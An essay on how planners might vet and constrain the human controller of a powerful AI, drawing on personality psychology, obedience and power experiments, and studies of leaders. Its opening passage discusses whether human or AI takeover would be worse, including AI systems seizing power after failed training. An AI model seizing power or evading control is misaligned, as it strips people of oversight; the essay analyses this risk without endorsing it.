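The same reasoning counts against the AI, since an AI that seized power would be one whose training had failed in some important way. Nobody knows much about the values of future systems, so the ones that take over could be far worse than average. Davidson thinks this effect is limited, because whether an AI seizes power depends largely on whether it has learned to cooperate and respect the law, and a system could fail at that while still wanting broadly good things. He leans towards thinking a human takeover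 would be worse, but he calls his work a rough research note. Against this view, he notes that a ruler who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat people, and that later AI systems may get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the grounds that AI systems often learn goals their developers did not intend, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction, which almost no competent person wants. Another commenter answered that no human has ever held as much power as a takeover would give. Past conquerors needed soldiers and subjects, but a ruler with sufficiently capable AI might need nobody. The first commenter replied that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people, even if only their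 fear. As long as some people survive a tyranny, there is a chance that things will improve. This seems a strong reason to consider extinction worse than most tyrannies, though it does not show which kind of takeover is more likely to cause extinction.

One commenter raised a different objection, which is close to situationism. The commenter suggested that AI systems look kinder than people partly because they have not faced the same temptations, and that with similar powers and incentives they would behave much as people do. Davidson based his favourable view of AI conduct on the models of early 2025, which had few chances to gain by behaving badly. If good conduct in an easy setting is weak evidence about a human candidate, it is also weak evidence about an AI.

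Davidson's most useful point for the planners is that a seizure of power is itself a kind of selection, and a very bad one, because it favours people willing to do what others would refuse to do. Leaving the post unfilled, or guarding it badly, therefore produces a controller who is worse than average. But even the best vetting doesn't screen out someone who takes the post by force without going through it. Planners would have to carefully vet both the official candidate and everyone who could plausibly take her place, including the company's executives, the engineers who can change the AI's instructions, and the people who guard the computers.

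## How much conduct depends on the person and how much on the situation

Vetting everyone who could plausibly take control of an AI is worthwhile only if something examiners learn about people predicts their later conduct. Psychologists have measured this for about a century, mostly with correlations. A correlation of 0 means that one measure does not help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. Cross-situational consistency is the correlation between people's behavior in one kind of situation and their behavior in another. Test validity is the correlation between candidates' scores on a selection test and the conduct the planners want to predict.

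### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they seemed unlikely to be caught. The researchers secretly copied the children's test answers, then had the children mark their own tests with the answer key in front of them. The children also did puzzles with their eyes supposedly shut, reported their own athletic results and handled boxes containing coins.

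Supervision mattered a good deal. In a set of May's tests reported by Time magazine, 3 percent of 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school cheated even while teachers watched closely, and more cheated when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

It matters more to the planners whether the same children cheated each time. On average, a child's conduct on one kind of test correlated with conduct on another at only about 0.23. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 means about 62 percent of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 38 percent of those who are honest on the first. When the two tests were nearly identical, such as two chances to copy from an answer key, the correlation was about 0.7.

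Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations, which is close to what Doris later called local traits. Roger Burton reanalysed their data in 1963 and argued that the children also had a modest general tendency to be honest. Both conclusions fit a correlation of 0.23. Sreenivasan objects that some children lie out of loyalty, which is a reason to think the real consistency was somewhat higher. Still, if a candidate has never padded her expenses, the planners have mainly learned how honest she is about expenses.

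### Mischel's ceiling

Walter Mischel extended this doubt to traits in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed studies that compared people's conduct with their questionnaire scores, their acquaintances' ratings, or their conduct in other settings. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.3, a ceiling that psychologists later raised to 0.4. Mischel concluded that nobody had demonstrated broad consistency in behaviour, except perhaps in intelligence. He later complained that some readers thought he was denying that personality exists.

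Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in conduct that the measured traits account for, which is 9 to 16 percent. The remaining 84 to 91 percent cannot all be credited to the situation, because it also includes measurement error, chance and every trait that the researchers did not measure. To find out how much situations matter, researchers have to measure the effects of situations too.

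In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several of the best-known experiments in social psychology, including those of Milgram and of Darley and Batson, into correlations. The effects of the situations were about 0.4. So the hurry that kept most seminary students from helping predicted their behaviour about as well as a good personality measure usually does. Anyone who thinks a correlation of 0.4 is too small to matter for personality would also have to dismiss the effects of the situation in Milgram's experiments.

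This comparison is limited because the size of a situational effect depends on which situations a researcher compares. In Milgram's experiments, the difference in obedience between the basic version and the one with orders by telephone corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Comparing the basic version with the one in which two colleagues refused gives a correlation of about 0.57. Typical correlations understate what either method can do at its best, because people who design institutions can look for the situations with the strongest effects, and people who select candidates can look for the most unusual ones.

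They may also overstate it, since small experiments tend to produce inflated estimates. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) warned that a correlation of 0.4 or more is probably a gross overestimate that will rarely reappear in a large sample or a replication. They suggested treating 0.2 as a medium effect and 0.3 as a large one. The warning applies both to personality tests and to experiments with 40 people per group.

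A recent large study of honesty fits this pattern. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. The researchers compared 21 versions of an honesty oath that people took beforehand. Ten of them raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. That is a good result for a few sentences of text, but a much smaller effect than the classic experiments suggest a change in the situation should have.

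### Averaging over many occasions

A single act is a poor measure of a person. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that Mischel's ceiling was low partly because so many studies had relied on single acts. In work published from 1979 onwards, he had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Records from one day usually predicted those from another poorly, with correlations below 0.3, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at around 0.8.

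If single acts correlate with each other at r, the total of n acts correlates with the total of another n acts at nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23 and nine tests in each total, the correlation is about 0.73. So nine varied tests of honesty would predict a child's average conduct on nine more tests quite well, even though one test predicts another badly.

William Fleeson later found something similar by asking students several times a day how they had been acting. Over about two weeks, a typical student was outgoing at some times and reserved at others, and one person's behaviour varied about as much as people differed from each other. But each student's average was very stable, with correlations as high as about 0.9 between students' averages in different parts of the period. Fleeson proposed thinking of a trait as the whole range of a person's behaviour, with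 an average that belongs to the person and variation around it that depends largely on circumstances.

Mischel accepted that averaging makes measurements more reliable but denied that it solved his problem. In 1982 he and Philip Peake published a study of conscientiousness among students at Carleton College, using measures such as punctuality and the neatness of lecture notes. Averaging over repeated occasions showed that students were quite consistent in the same kind of situation. But the average correlation between different kinds of situation was only about 0.13, so a student who was always on time for class might keep messy notes.

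Epstein's advice is still useful to the planners. They should observe each candidate many times, in settings as different as possible, and give little weight to any single impressive act. Interviews are a particularly poor setting because every candidate is trying to impress someone. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, notes that behaviour with a goal, such as trying to impress someone, is more likely to depend on the situation than expressive habits such as how loudly people talk, which are probably consistent across situations.

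A person's average conduct is also a weaker guide to her worst day than to her usual one. A good average is enough in a colleague, because an occasional lapse does little harm. But the controller of a powerful AI could do irreversible damage with one decision, so her worst day matters most.

### Unethical choices at work

Workplaces resemble the controller's situation more closely than classrooms do. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices in organisations. They sorted the causes into characteristics of the person ("bad apples"), features of the particular issue ("bad cases") and features of the organisation ("bad barrels").

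Machiavellian people made more unethical choices, with a correlation a little under 0.3. People also behaved worse when the harm seemed slight, when colleagues did not agree that the act was wrong, and when the organisation encouraged everyone to look after themselves. Having a code of conduct made little difference, but enforcing one reduced unethical choices. A charter meant to control an AI's owner may therefore do little unless someone has the power to enforce it.

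Kish-Gephart and colleagues were also surprised to find that several of these factors predicted actual conduct better than they predicted stated intentions. Much of the research, though, relied on people's answers about imaginary cases or their reports of their own conduct. The people studied were employees and students, whose superiors could punish them, so the research provides little evidence about how the same traits work in someone nobody can punish.

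One personality trait predicts cheating better than most. Daniel Heck, Isabel Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies, with 5,002 participants, in which people could earn money by lying about something like a private dice roll. People who scored high on honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity and fairness with little interest in wealth or status, were clearly less likely to cheat. Of the other traits the researchers examined, only agreeableness was also linked to less cheating, and it didn't improve the prediction once they accounted for honesty-humility. Candidates for control of a powerful AI would have a strong incentive to make themselves look good on a personality questionnaire, which these participants had little reason to do.

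### What became of the obedience experiments

Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's experiment in full, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protests. In the version he copied, 79 percent of Milgram's subjects who went past this point had continued to the end, so Burger could estimate what his own 70 participants would have done. In his basic condition, 70 percent were ready to continue beyond 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's subjects. If 79 percent of those who were ready to continue had gone to the end, about 55 percent of the participants in that condition would have finished, compared with 65 percent in Milgram's experiment.

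*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, published in 2017 by Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, describes a partial replication in Poland with 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69. About 90 percent were willing to give the largest shock, according to IBTimes UK's *Would you unwillingly deliver a painful electric shock to another person*. The shocks were weaker than Milgram's, as Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* notes, and stopped at about the level where Burger stopped, so the fair comparison is with Milgram's 82.5 percent. More people refused when the learner was a woman, but the researchers cautioned in a release from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

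*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of Milgram's obedience experiment staged in a television studio. The 76 participants, adults from the Paris area, believed they were taking part in the pilot of a game show. The host, a well-known weather presenter, told them to punish another contestant's wrong answers with shocks of up to 460 volts. In the standard condition, 81 percent obeyed to the end. When the host left the stage, 28 percent did, but that condition had only seven participants.

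The high rate of obedience has held up in new countries and settings, but Milgram's finding that few people continue once their colleagues refuse has held up less well. That finding is the main experimental support for protecting dissent. Burger had one accomplice refuse partway through, and 63 percent of the participants who saw this were still ready to continue. Arthur Miller confirms in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this was not significantly lower than in the basic condition. In the French game show, a production assistant ran onto the stage and asked for the game to stop because it was immoral. The host brushed her aside, and 74 percent of the participants still went to the end.

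With only 30 people in Burger's group and 19 in the French one, both studies could have missed a real effect. But unlike Milgram's version, both also had only one objector, and in the game show the host overruled her in front of everyone. Milgram's subjects stopped almost at once when two experimenters of equal rank disagreed. Planners should probably not expect much from one official who is free to complain. An official whose refusal stops the operation looks like a better safeguard.

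Another critic, the Australian psychologist and writer Gina Perry, listened to recordings of Milgram's experiments in his archive at Yale for her book *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012). She found that the experimenter often went well beyond his four scripted replies, in one case pressing a woman to continue 26 times, so some of what looked like ready obedience was the result of long argument.

Perry also found that many subjects had doubted that the shocks were real. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only 56 percent said they had fully believed the learner was receiving painful shocks. In a 2020 paper, Perry and colleagues reanalyzed figures that Milgram's assistant had compiled but Milgram had left out, and found that subjects who believed in the shocks were more likely to refuse. If so, Milgram overestimated how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. It is hard to be sure, because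 the subjects answered after they had learned that the shocks were fake, and those who had gone up to 450 volts had a strong motive to say they had suspected a trick.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's subjects did what the experimenter wanted because they identified with him and thought the research was worth some unpleasantness, rather than out of obedience. Only the last of the experimenter's four scripted replies is plainly an order, and it was the least effective. In Burger's replication, everyone who heard it refused to continue. Haslam and Reicher also had people judge how far each of Milgram's variants would lead a subject to identify with the experimenter, and these judgements closely matched the actual obedience rates.

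The distress of Milgram's subjects does not fit well with the picture of willing helpers. Tomasz Grzyb, one of the Polish researchers, told IBTimes UK that his participants said they wanted to stop and then pressed the next switch. But people can believe in a cause and hate what it requires of them. People will often join a controller's office because they believe in the project. If Haslam and Reicher are right that identification matters more than orders, these employees will be the slowest to object, and the planners should fill some posts with people who do not care much whether the project succeeds.

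### When good traits do harm

The French researchers also studied which participants had given the strongest shocks. About eight months after the game show, an interviewer phoned participants from every condition except the one in which the host left, and 66 people answered a survey that seemed unrelated to the show. More conscientious people had given stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.34), as had more agreeable people (0.26). Bègue and colleagues had predicted both results, because agreeable people avoid upsetting others and conscientious people like to meet expectations. Participants further to the left politically had given weaker shocks. So had women who had taken part in strikes and protests or were willing to, but the researchers found no such link among men.

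Some evidence supports Zeller's suggestion that reliable, cooperative people find it hardest to refuse, but it is limited. With 66 people, the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47, and having been on the game show might have changed how people answered. Bègue and colleagues also mention another experiment, in which participants could report an unethical request and none of the standard personality measures predicted who obeyed.

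In the studies of cheating, agreeable people were less likely to lie for money, but in the game show they were more likely to give a stranger severe shocks. Both results make sense, since an agreeable person dislikes taking advantage of others and making a scene. Agreeableness looks much like one of Christian Miller's mixed traits.

### An illustration: the best of 1,000 candidates

A correlation of 0.3 is of little use for predicting what one particular person will do, but it is much more useful for choosing one person from a large number. Suppose, as a hypothetical illustration, that 65 percent of people would do some harmful thing in situation A and 10 percent would do it in situation B. These percentages match the shares of Milgram's subjects who gave the maximum shock in the basic version of his experiment and in the version where two colleagues refused to continue.

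1. Treat people's tendency to do the harmful thing as a normal variable, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person does it if their tendency is above a threshold that depends on the situation. For 65 percent of people to be above it, the threshold in A must be −0.385. For 10 percent, the threshold in B must be 1.282.
2. Give 1,000 candidates a test on which a high score goes with a low tendency to do harm, and choose the one with the highest score. The best of 1,000 scores is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.
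3. If the test has a validity of 0.3, the winner's expected tendency is 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.972 below average.
4. The test leaves a lot unknown, so the winner's actual tendency may be higher or lower than this. The standard deviation of that uncertainty is √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954.
5. In A, the threshold is (−0.385 + 0.972) / 0.954 = 0.62 standard deviations above the winner's expected tendency, which leaves a 27 percent chance of harm. In B, it is (1.282 + 0.972) / 0.954 = 2.36 standard deviations above, which leaves 0.9 percent.

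The same steps give the other figures in this table. The best of ten candidates scores about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

| Who gets the post | Chance of harm in A | Chance of harm in B |
|---|---|---|
| A random person | 65% | 10% |
| Best of 1,000, validity 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| Best of 10, validity 0.3 | 47% | 3% |
| Best of 1,000, validity 0.3 | 27% | 0.9% |

A test that Mischel would have considered weak cuts the risk in A by more than half. Moving a random person from A to B cuts it further, from 65 percent to 10. Doing both brings it below 1 percent, so the planners in this example should do both. Selection also reduces the risk by a larger factor in the better situation, about elevenfold in B compared with less than threefold in A, because only people with an unusually strong tendency do harm in B, and the test makes such people unlikely to be chosen.

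Someone who expects institutions to fail can read A as the situation after that failure. In that situation, the choice of person makes a large difference, but a carefully chosen controller still does the harmful thing more than a quarter of the time.

The quality of the test matters more than the number of candidates. Going from one candidate to ten lowers the risk in situation A from 65 percent to 47 percent, but lowering it to 27 percent takes another 990, and there will probably never be 1,000 serious candidates for control of a powerful AI. The best of 1,000 candidates, chosen by a test with a validity of only 0.1, is riskier in both situations than the best of ten chosen by a test with a validity of 0.3.

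These estimates assume, among other things that may not hold, that the bell curve and the link between test scores and conduct still apply at the extreme. About one person in 1,700 scores at least 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a study of a few hundred people would probably include nobody who scored as high as the winner. If conduct stopped improving with scores above 2 standard deviations, the risk for the best of 1,000 would be about 41 percent in A and 2.4 percent in B.

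Candidates may also game the test. Suppose that one in a hundred has learned to give perfect answers and scores higher than any honest candidate. Among 1,000 candidates there will be about ten such people, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winning score then reflects only good preparation, and the risk returns to 65 percent in A and 10 percent in B, or higher if people who cheat on the test are also more willing to do harm. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include someone who can beat the test.

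The most doubtful assumption is that the test is equally valid in both situations. Researchers can measure a test's validity only where they can observe what people do afterwards, and nobody has yet held sole control of a very powerful AI. Validity might fall as far between settings as Mischel and Peake's 0.13 suggests, and a trait that employers value might even predict worse conduct, as the French game show suggests. If the test had a validity of −0.1 in the actual post, choosing the top scorer out of 1,000 would be worse than drawing lots, raising the risk to about 76 percent in A and 17 percent in B.

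## What power does to the people who hold it

A selection test that works well for ordinary jobs could still fail for the controller of a powerful AI, because few ordinary jobs give anyone much power. The English historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". People who agree with him may believe any of three things. Power may change its holders, so that a decent candidate becomes a worse person in office. It may reveal their character by freeing them to act on motives they always had. Or it may attract people who are worse than average to begin with.

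All three hypotheses could be true at once, but they call for different precautions.

| Hypothesis | What it implies for selection | What it implies for situation design |
|---|---|---|
| Change | A good test result goes out of date once the candidate takes office | Fixed terms, repeated checks and limits on how much power one person holds |
| Revelation | Examiners can learn a lot from how candidates treated people who depended on them | Safeguards matter most if the examiners have made a mistake |
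| Attraction | Planners should look beyond the people who apply | Terms that make the post less appealing to people who want power |

Power's attraction for dangerous people can greatly increase their share of applicants. If one person in 20 is dangerous, and dangerous people are five times as likely as others to apply, about one applicant in five will be dangerous.

Researchers cannot easily separate the hypotheses by observing real rulers, because a corrupt minister may have been corrupt before she took office. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

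### What happened to honest leaders

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave business students in Switzerland real control over other students' pay. In their first experiment, 162 randomly chosen leaders each decided once, anonymously, how to pay themselves and their followers, who had no say. A leader could keep the default split, make it more equal, or take extra. For every five extra points a leader took, the followers lost six in total, so taking extra left the group poorer.

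Leaders had either one follower or three, and some in each group had a fourth option that let them take three times as much extra. About 39 percent of leaders with one follower and no fourth option took extra. About 60 percent did so when they had three followers or the fourth option but not both, and 78 percent did when they had both.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders, who had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty weeks before the game. Just before the game, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and about 97 percent chose the default or the more equal split. The researchers announced this result to everyone and then appointed the leaders. Each leader started with one follower and made five decisions in each of three stages. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and in the third they received the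 most lucrative option. The other 96 carried on as before.

Among leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of taking extra at all five opportunities rose from 20 percent in the first stage to 25 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. Among the rest, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Bendahan and colleagues also looked at leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take extra. In the last two stages, 47 percent of those with little power never took extra, compared with 19 percent of those who had gained power.

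Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start. Their conduct still got worse when they gained power, and the researchers found no sign that it got worse more slowly than other people's. Honest leaders therefore probably kept some of their initial advantage. But only 72 leaders were in the group that gained power, so the experiment could have missed a moderate protective effect of honesty.

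The estimated effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high levels of testosterone in their saliva as in those with low levels. Conscientious leaders also became more selfish over time, much as conscientious contestants gave stronger shocks in the French game show. But the finding about leaders covers those with and without extra power, so it may have nothing to do with power.

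It is less clear that power changed anyone's character. The new option in the third stage paid much better, so a leader who had always been willing to break her own rule for enough money would have first done so then. In the second stage, when a leader took extra, three followers lost 20 points each, whereas before a single follower had lost 60, so taking extra may have seemed less harmful. Bendahan and colleagues did not take the extra power away to see whether the leaders' restraint came back, which would have been one way to test for lasting change.

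*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke et al., 2019) found more direct evidence of change. The study varied the same two kinds of power and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral questions. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles. Mead et al. (2018) suggested that power might also make people feel more entitled, especially those with high testosterone.

Planners need to know whether power tempts the person who holds it or causes a lasting change in how she thinks. If it tempts her, they can prevent much of the harm by removing the options that would benefit her most at other people's expense. If it changes how she thinks, she may also start making worse decisions when she has nothing to gain, and she will be a poor judge of whether her thinking has changed.

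### Whether power reveals character

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, proposed that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, meaning how important being moral is to their sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. If this is right, a well-chosen controller might behave better with power than she did before she had it.

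Bendahan and colleagues knew of this result and expected honesty to protect the leaders in their study in a similar way, but it did not. Honesty and moral identity may be different things. The kind of power also differed, since DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over money. A person given control of an AI would have both, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide.

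A much larger body of research seems to support the view that power reveals character. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a late-2025 review by Tyler Sabey and colleagues of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants. People with power were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and sexually harass people. Sabey concludes that power magnifies what is already there. He advises selecting the right people for power or training them beforehand.

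The review is weaker evidence that power magnifies character than its size suggests. If power made everyone bolder, the same person would both help more and act more aggressively. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to measure people beforehand and see whether power moves them in different directions. DeCelles and colleagues found that it did. Bendahan and colleagues tested whether power had a stronger effect on leaders who had already been selfish in an earlier game, and whether its effect varied with age, sex or extraversion, and found nothing significant.

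Sabey and colleagues also found that power affects behaviour more through feelings than through thought, and that it increases attention to rewards more than it reduces attention to threats. A controller might therefore read every warning from her staff and still be too hopeful to act on any.

If power reveals character, the best evidence about a candidate is how she behaved after each promotion. Examiners could ask people who worked with her before and after she gained authority over them. But like the rest of her record, their accounts are a weaker guide to how she would behave in a post unlike any she has held.

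### Who volunteered for the prison

The Stanford prison experiment is probably the most famous demonstration that power corrupts. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues advertised for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. They chose the 24 of 75 applicants who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days. He concluded that a powerful situation had led good people to do evil.

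Because the guards and prisoners were assigned at random, differences between them were probably not due to existing differences in personality. But neither group was necessarily typical, because all of them had answered an advertisement about prison. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, tested what difference this might make. They placed nearly the same advertisement, offering $70 a day, in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. A second version left out the words "of prison life". After excluding people with a history of crime, repeated antisocial behaviour or mental illness in themselves or their families, they had 30 male applicants for the prison study and 61 for the other.

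The prison volunteers scored higher than the ordinary volunteers on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and social dominance (a preference for some groups to rank above others), and lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were small, between about a quarter and two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers then used the scores to guess which advertisement each man had answered. They were right for about 93 percent of the ordinary volunteers but only 53 percent of the prison volunteers, or 80 percent overall. Guessing that every man had answered the ordinary advertisement would have been right 67 percent of the time.

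The prison volunteers might have exaggerated their toughness to seem suitable. To check, the researchers asked other students to answer as if they were applying for one study or the other, and the two sets of answers did not differ. Nobody put the volunteers in a prison, so the study provides no evidence about how they would have behaved there. The manuscript version, *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, acknowledges that volunteers in 2004 may have differed from those in 1971. But it adds a clue from the Stanford experiment itself, where Zimbardo's participants averaged about 4.57 on an old authoritarianism questionnaire. The people on whom researchers had developed the questionnaire averaged 3.78, and a group of inmates at San Quentin prison averaged 4.73.

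In *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, a reply to criticism from Zimbardo and his colleague Craig Haney, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) said they valued the Stanford experiment but thought it took too little account of how people get into a situation. They had also suggested, the British Psychological Society reports, that similar people in the same place may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". An AI controller's office could have the same problem if everyone who applies to work there likes power.

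Later criticism of the Stanford experiment weakens Zimbardo's conclusion even more. Thibault Le Texier searched the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the staff had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners and had not told them they too were subjects. Zimbardo had borrowed much of the design from a mock prison that some of his students had run three months earlier. The data were incomplete and biased, and participants rarely forgot they were in an experiment.

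Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019) argue in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* that the guards were cruel because they believed they were serving a worthy cause. They point to a recording in which the student playing the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher, and says this will contribute to prison reform. Haslam and Reicher gave much the same explanation for Milgram's results.

The Stanford experiment is therefore very poor evidence that power alone makes ordinary people cruel. It also does not show that bad character was the cause, since instructions from the people in charge are part of the situation.

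### Choosing leaders partly by lot

One way to weaken the attraction of power is to make ambition less useful for gaining it. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, describe how the University of Basel did this after powerful families had been controlling the appointment of professors. Under a law of 1718, the university's governing body first decided which candidates were qualified. If there were more than three, the professors were divided by lot into three groups, and each group proposed one candidate by secret vote. A final lottery chose one of the three. Athens had filled many offices entirely by lot, and Venice alternated lotteries with votes to choose its doge, the head of the republic.

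Berger and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory by appointing group leaders through a competition, a lottery, or a lottery among candidates who had done well in the competition. They measured abuse of power much as Bendahan and colleagues had. They focused mainly on overconfident people, because winning a contest may convince them that they are exceptional and deserve more than others. According to *Randomly selecting leaders could prove to be a remedy for hubris* (2020), overconfident leaders abused their power less when they owed the post partly to luck than when they had won it through competition alone.

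Berger and colleagues assigned people to the three selection methods at random, so their results suggest that how someone gets a post changes how they behave in it. If that is right, a fierce contest for control of an AI could do harm even if the best candidate won. The experiment did not test whether a lottery would discourage power-hungry people from applying.

A lottery may pass over the best candidate. The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of the effect. With ten candidates and a test validity of 0.3, drawing lots among the top three instead of appointing the top scorer raises the chance of harm from 47 to about 53 percent in situation A, and from 3 to about 5 percent in situation B. However, a fraud who has learned to beat the test, and would otherwise be certain to win, has only a one in three chance in the lottery. The lottery looks worthwhile if the planners think someone has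 probably cheated, but not if they trust the test.

A lottery among volunteers still selects from people who want power. To reduce this bias further, the planners could also nominate qualified people who had not applied, though these people would have to be free to refuse. Someone would also need to monitor whoever runs the draw.

### How much of the research holds up

Much of the research on power gave participants no actual power. Researchers often asked people to remember a time when they had power over someone, hoping the memory would affect what they did next. This is a form of priming, and independent teams have struggled to reproduce many priming effects. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) attributes these failures to small studies and selective publication. If many teams run small experiments and journals publish only the successes, an effect that does not exist can look well established.

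A small experiment on power posing reported in 2010 that standing or sitting in expansive postures for two minutes raised people's testosterone and made them readier to take risks. Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (2015). The participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and willingness to take risks didn't change.

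Lammers et al. defend the method of asking people to recall a time they had power. They found that its effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily people could remember one, which might explain why some attempts to repeat the experiments failed. They may be right, but if the effect disappears whenever people struggle to remember an example, it is not much use for predicting how years of real power would affect someone.

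*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined studies of whether temporary feelings of power make people less helpful or generous. Across 48 papers with 14,871 participants, it found no significant overall effect. One estimate put the average at 0.09 standard deviations less helpful behaviour, with a plausible range from 0.28 less to 0.10 more. Results varied considerably between studies, and depended partly on whether other people could see the behaviour. A more recent paper, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), reports a benefit, as its title indicates. These findings give little support to the broad claim that feeling powerful makes people unkind.

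Priming may not be the only problem, because Zhu and colleagues found that the way researchers produced the feeling of power made no significant difference to the results. Still, experiments in which leaders can take real money from real followers do not depend on anyone's memories and are closer to the planners' question. Bendahan and colleagues found the same effect of power in both of their experiments, which is encouraging, but no separate team has yet repeated their result about honest leaders in a large sample.

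Holding power may also make people more careful. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined results from 154 papers and distinguished actual power from the feeling of power. Actual power made people feel powerful, which made them bolder, but it also separately made them more restrained. Experiments that only make people feel powerful would not show this restraining effect.

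### From students to a controller

The leaders in the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues earned an average of $59, and none earned more than $98. We don't know whether much larger stakes would make people more selfish or more careful. Money may also be the wrong temptation to study, because a controller could want revenge, admiration or the success of a cause. The leaders were about 21 years old and held power for part of a morning, so the experiment provides no evidence about what ten years in office would do.

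Real rulers hold power for longer than the students did, but they also have rivals. A controller whose AI had made every rival harmless would in one respect be more like the students than like a president, because the students' followers could not resist and nobody could find out who had taken the money. Neither the laboratory evidence nor the history of national leaders comes close to directly testing the power she would have.

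The idea that power changes people has the best experimental support, if it means only that people behave more selfishly when they gain power and can profit from it. Whether their character changes permanently is unknown. The planners should therefore assume that an honest controller will behave somewhat worse in office, and should not leave out a safeguard because she is honest.

It is plausible that power reveals the character people already have, but the studies disagree about which traits matter, so a questionnaire on moral identity would be a weak basis for choosing anyone. The evidence that power attracts people likely to abuse it comes mainly from 30 men who answered an advertisement. That is enough to justify looking beyond the people who apply, which has little downside, but not to assume that everyone who wants the post is dangerous.

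Bendahan and colleagues' results suggest that testing a candidate with a little power first could be misleading. The leaders they studied became only slightly more selfish when they gained followers, and the change was too small to rule out chance. The large increase came in the last stage, when they could take much more for themselves. A candidate could honestly pass a trial with limited power and still give in to temptation once she had the full powers of the post.

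## Whether institutions can hold the controller of a powerful AI

No trial can guarantee that a controller will behave well, so somebody has to be able to stop her once she is in office. National governments provide the longest record of attempts to restrain powerful people, and some restrain their leaders far less than others do.

### What happens when leaders die in office

It is hard to tell from growth figures how much a leader matters, because growth can also affect how long leaders stay in office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Their data covered national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 such deaths for which they could compare growth before and after. They excluded assassinations because changes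 in the country might have provoked them.

For each death, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before and the five years after. The next leader might be better or worse, so they looked for unusually large changes in either direction. Their measure, J, is the average squared change in growth divided by the squared change that ordinary ups and downs would produce. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. It was 1.31 across all 57 deaths, 1.62 for the 29 autocrats and 1.00 for the 22 leaders of democracies.

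The formula √((J − 1) × σ² / T) converts J into an effect on growth. Here σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is five years. For autocrats this gives √(0.62 × 6² / 5), or about 2.1. If one ruler's quality is unrelated to the next one's, an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to growth every year. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

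Institutions seemed to matter even among autocrats. Jones and Olken found that the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties, but they could not detect it for the 15 whose countries had parties. They found a similar difference between autocrats with and without a legislature.

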